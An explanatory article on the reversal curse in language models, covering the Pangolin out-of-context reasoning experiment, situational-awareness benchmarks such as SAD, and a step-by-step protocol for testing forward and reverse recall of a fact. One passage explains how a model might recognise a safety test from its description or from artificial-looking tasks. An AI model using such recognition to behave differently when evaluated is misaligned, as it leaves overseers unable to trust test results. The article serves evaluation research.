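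Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment in which separate training documents stated that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. It had to get from Latent to Pangolin and then from Pangolin to German, and the documents named each pair in that order. If every document had said "Pangolin comes from Latent AI" instead, the first step would have reversed the order in the text, and under the reversal curse the model would usually fail.

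Lampinen and colleagues doubt that the result shows flexible use of stored facts. The words "Latent", "Pangolin" and "German" might be associated strongly enough to give away the answer, and success rates in such studies are usually low. They also cite later evidence of a stronger ability. In a 2025 study by Cook and colleagues, models learned a function's code in training and could then execute it.

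Researchers have since built broader tests of what models know about themselves. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes one called SAD, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. The direction of the questions matters in tests like this. A paper about a safety test usually names it before describing it, so giving a model the name and asking for the description is a forward question. A model taking the test is given the tasks without the name, so it has to recall the name from the description.

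One-way recall could therefore prevent a model from recognising a test that it can describe in detail. Depending on this would be unwise, because some documents put the description before the name, and a model that reasons before answering could list the tests it can recall and compare each with the tasks in front of it. A model may also detect that a task looks artificial, and so recognise a test without naming it.

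### Checking one fact

Combining these methods can show what a model can do with a particular fact. For example, WikiProfile includes the fact that Bobby Paterson formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The answer to the forward question is Paterson, and the answer to the reverse question is the band.

The tester should first check that each question has only one right answer. The mention of Friends Again is also a problem, because the model might use it to identify the band without using Paterson's name. A control question can detect this: "Which band did three former members of Friends Again form?" If the model answers that correctly, the reverse question is a poor test of whether it can recall the band from Paterson's name.

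The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, with web search and thinking switched off, and count wrong answers and refusals separately. Several attempts are necessary because a model that is right 20% of the time will fail eight independent attempts in a row about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17).

Next, the tester repeats the reverse question with four bands to choose from, leaving out Friends Again because the question already mentions it. Repetition helps less here because a model biased toward one of the four names may choose it all eight times, with a one-in-four chance of being right. The tester can detect this bias by asking about a musician from another of the four bands and seeing whether the model again chooses Love and Money.

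Finally, the tester puts the Wikipedia passage into the prompt and asks the reverse question again. The table shows what each pattern likely means.

| Forward | Reverse | Reverse with options | Reverse with source | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The model can recall the fact from both names | Whether it has a shared record or two entries |
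| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Unaided recall works only forwards | Whether a reverse link exists, since the model could check each option forwards |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Unaided recall works only forwards, and options don't help | Whether the model failed to compare the options or preferred another name |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | The model can get from Paterson to the band | Whether its training text named Paterson first |
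| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | The model may have a usable trace of the fact | Whether it guessed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model can use the fact once it has read it | Whether its weights contain the fact |
| Any | Any | Any | Wrong | The question, the passage or the model's reading of it is at fault | What the earlier failures mean |

The first row is the easiest to overinterpret. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models able to answer in both directions stored the fact as two separate entries, so success in both directions doesn't prove that an edit can change the fact, or an unlearning method remove it, in one step.

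If the model fails the reverse question, the tester can repeat the question with thinking switched on. A correct answer shows that the model can reach the fact with more reasoning, though it may have done so by checking candidates. To test unlearning, the tester should run the whole procedure before and after the unlearning method is applied, because only a change between the two runs can show what the method did. Someone who only needs the name of the band can skip these tests and read the passage, checking that it is about the right Bobby Paterson.
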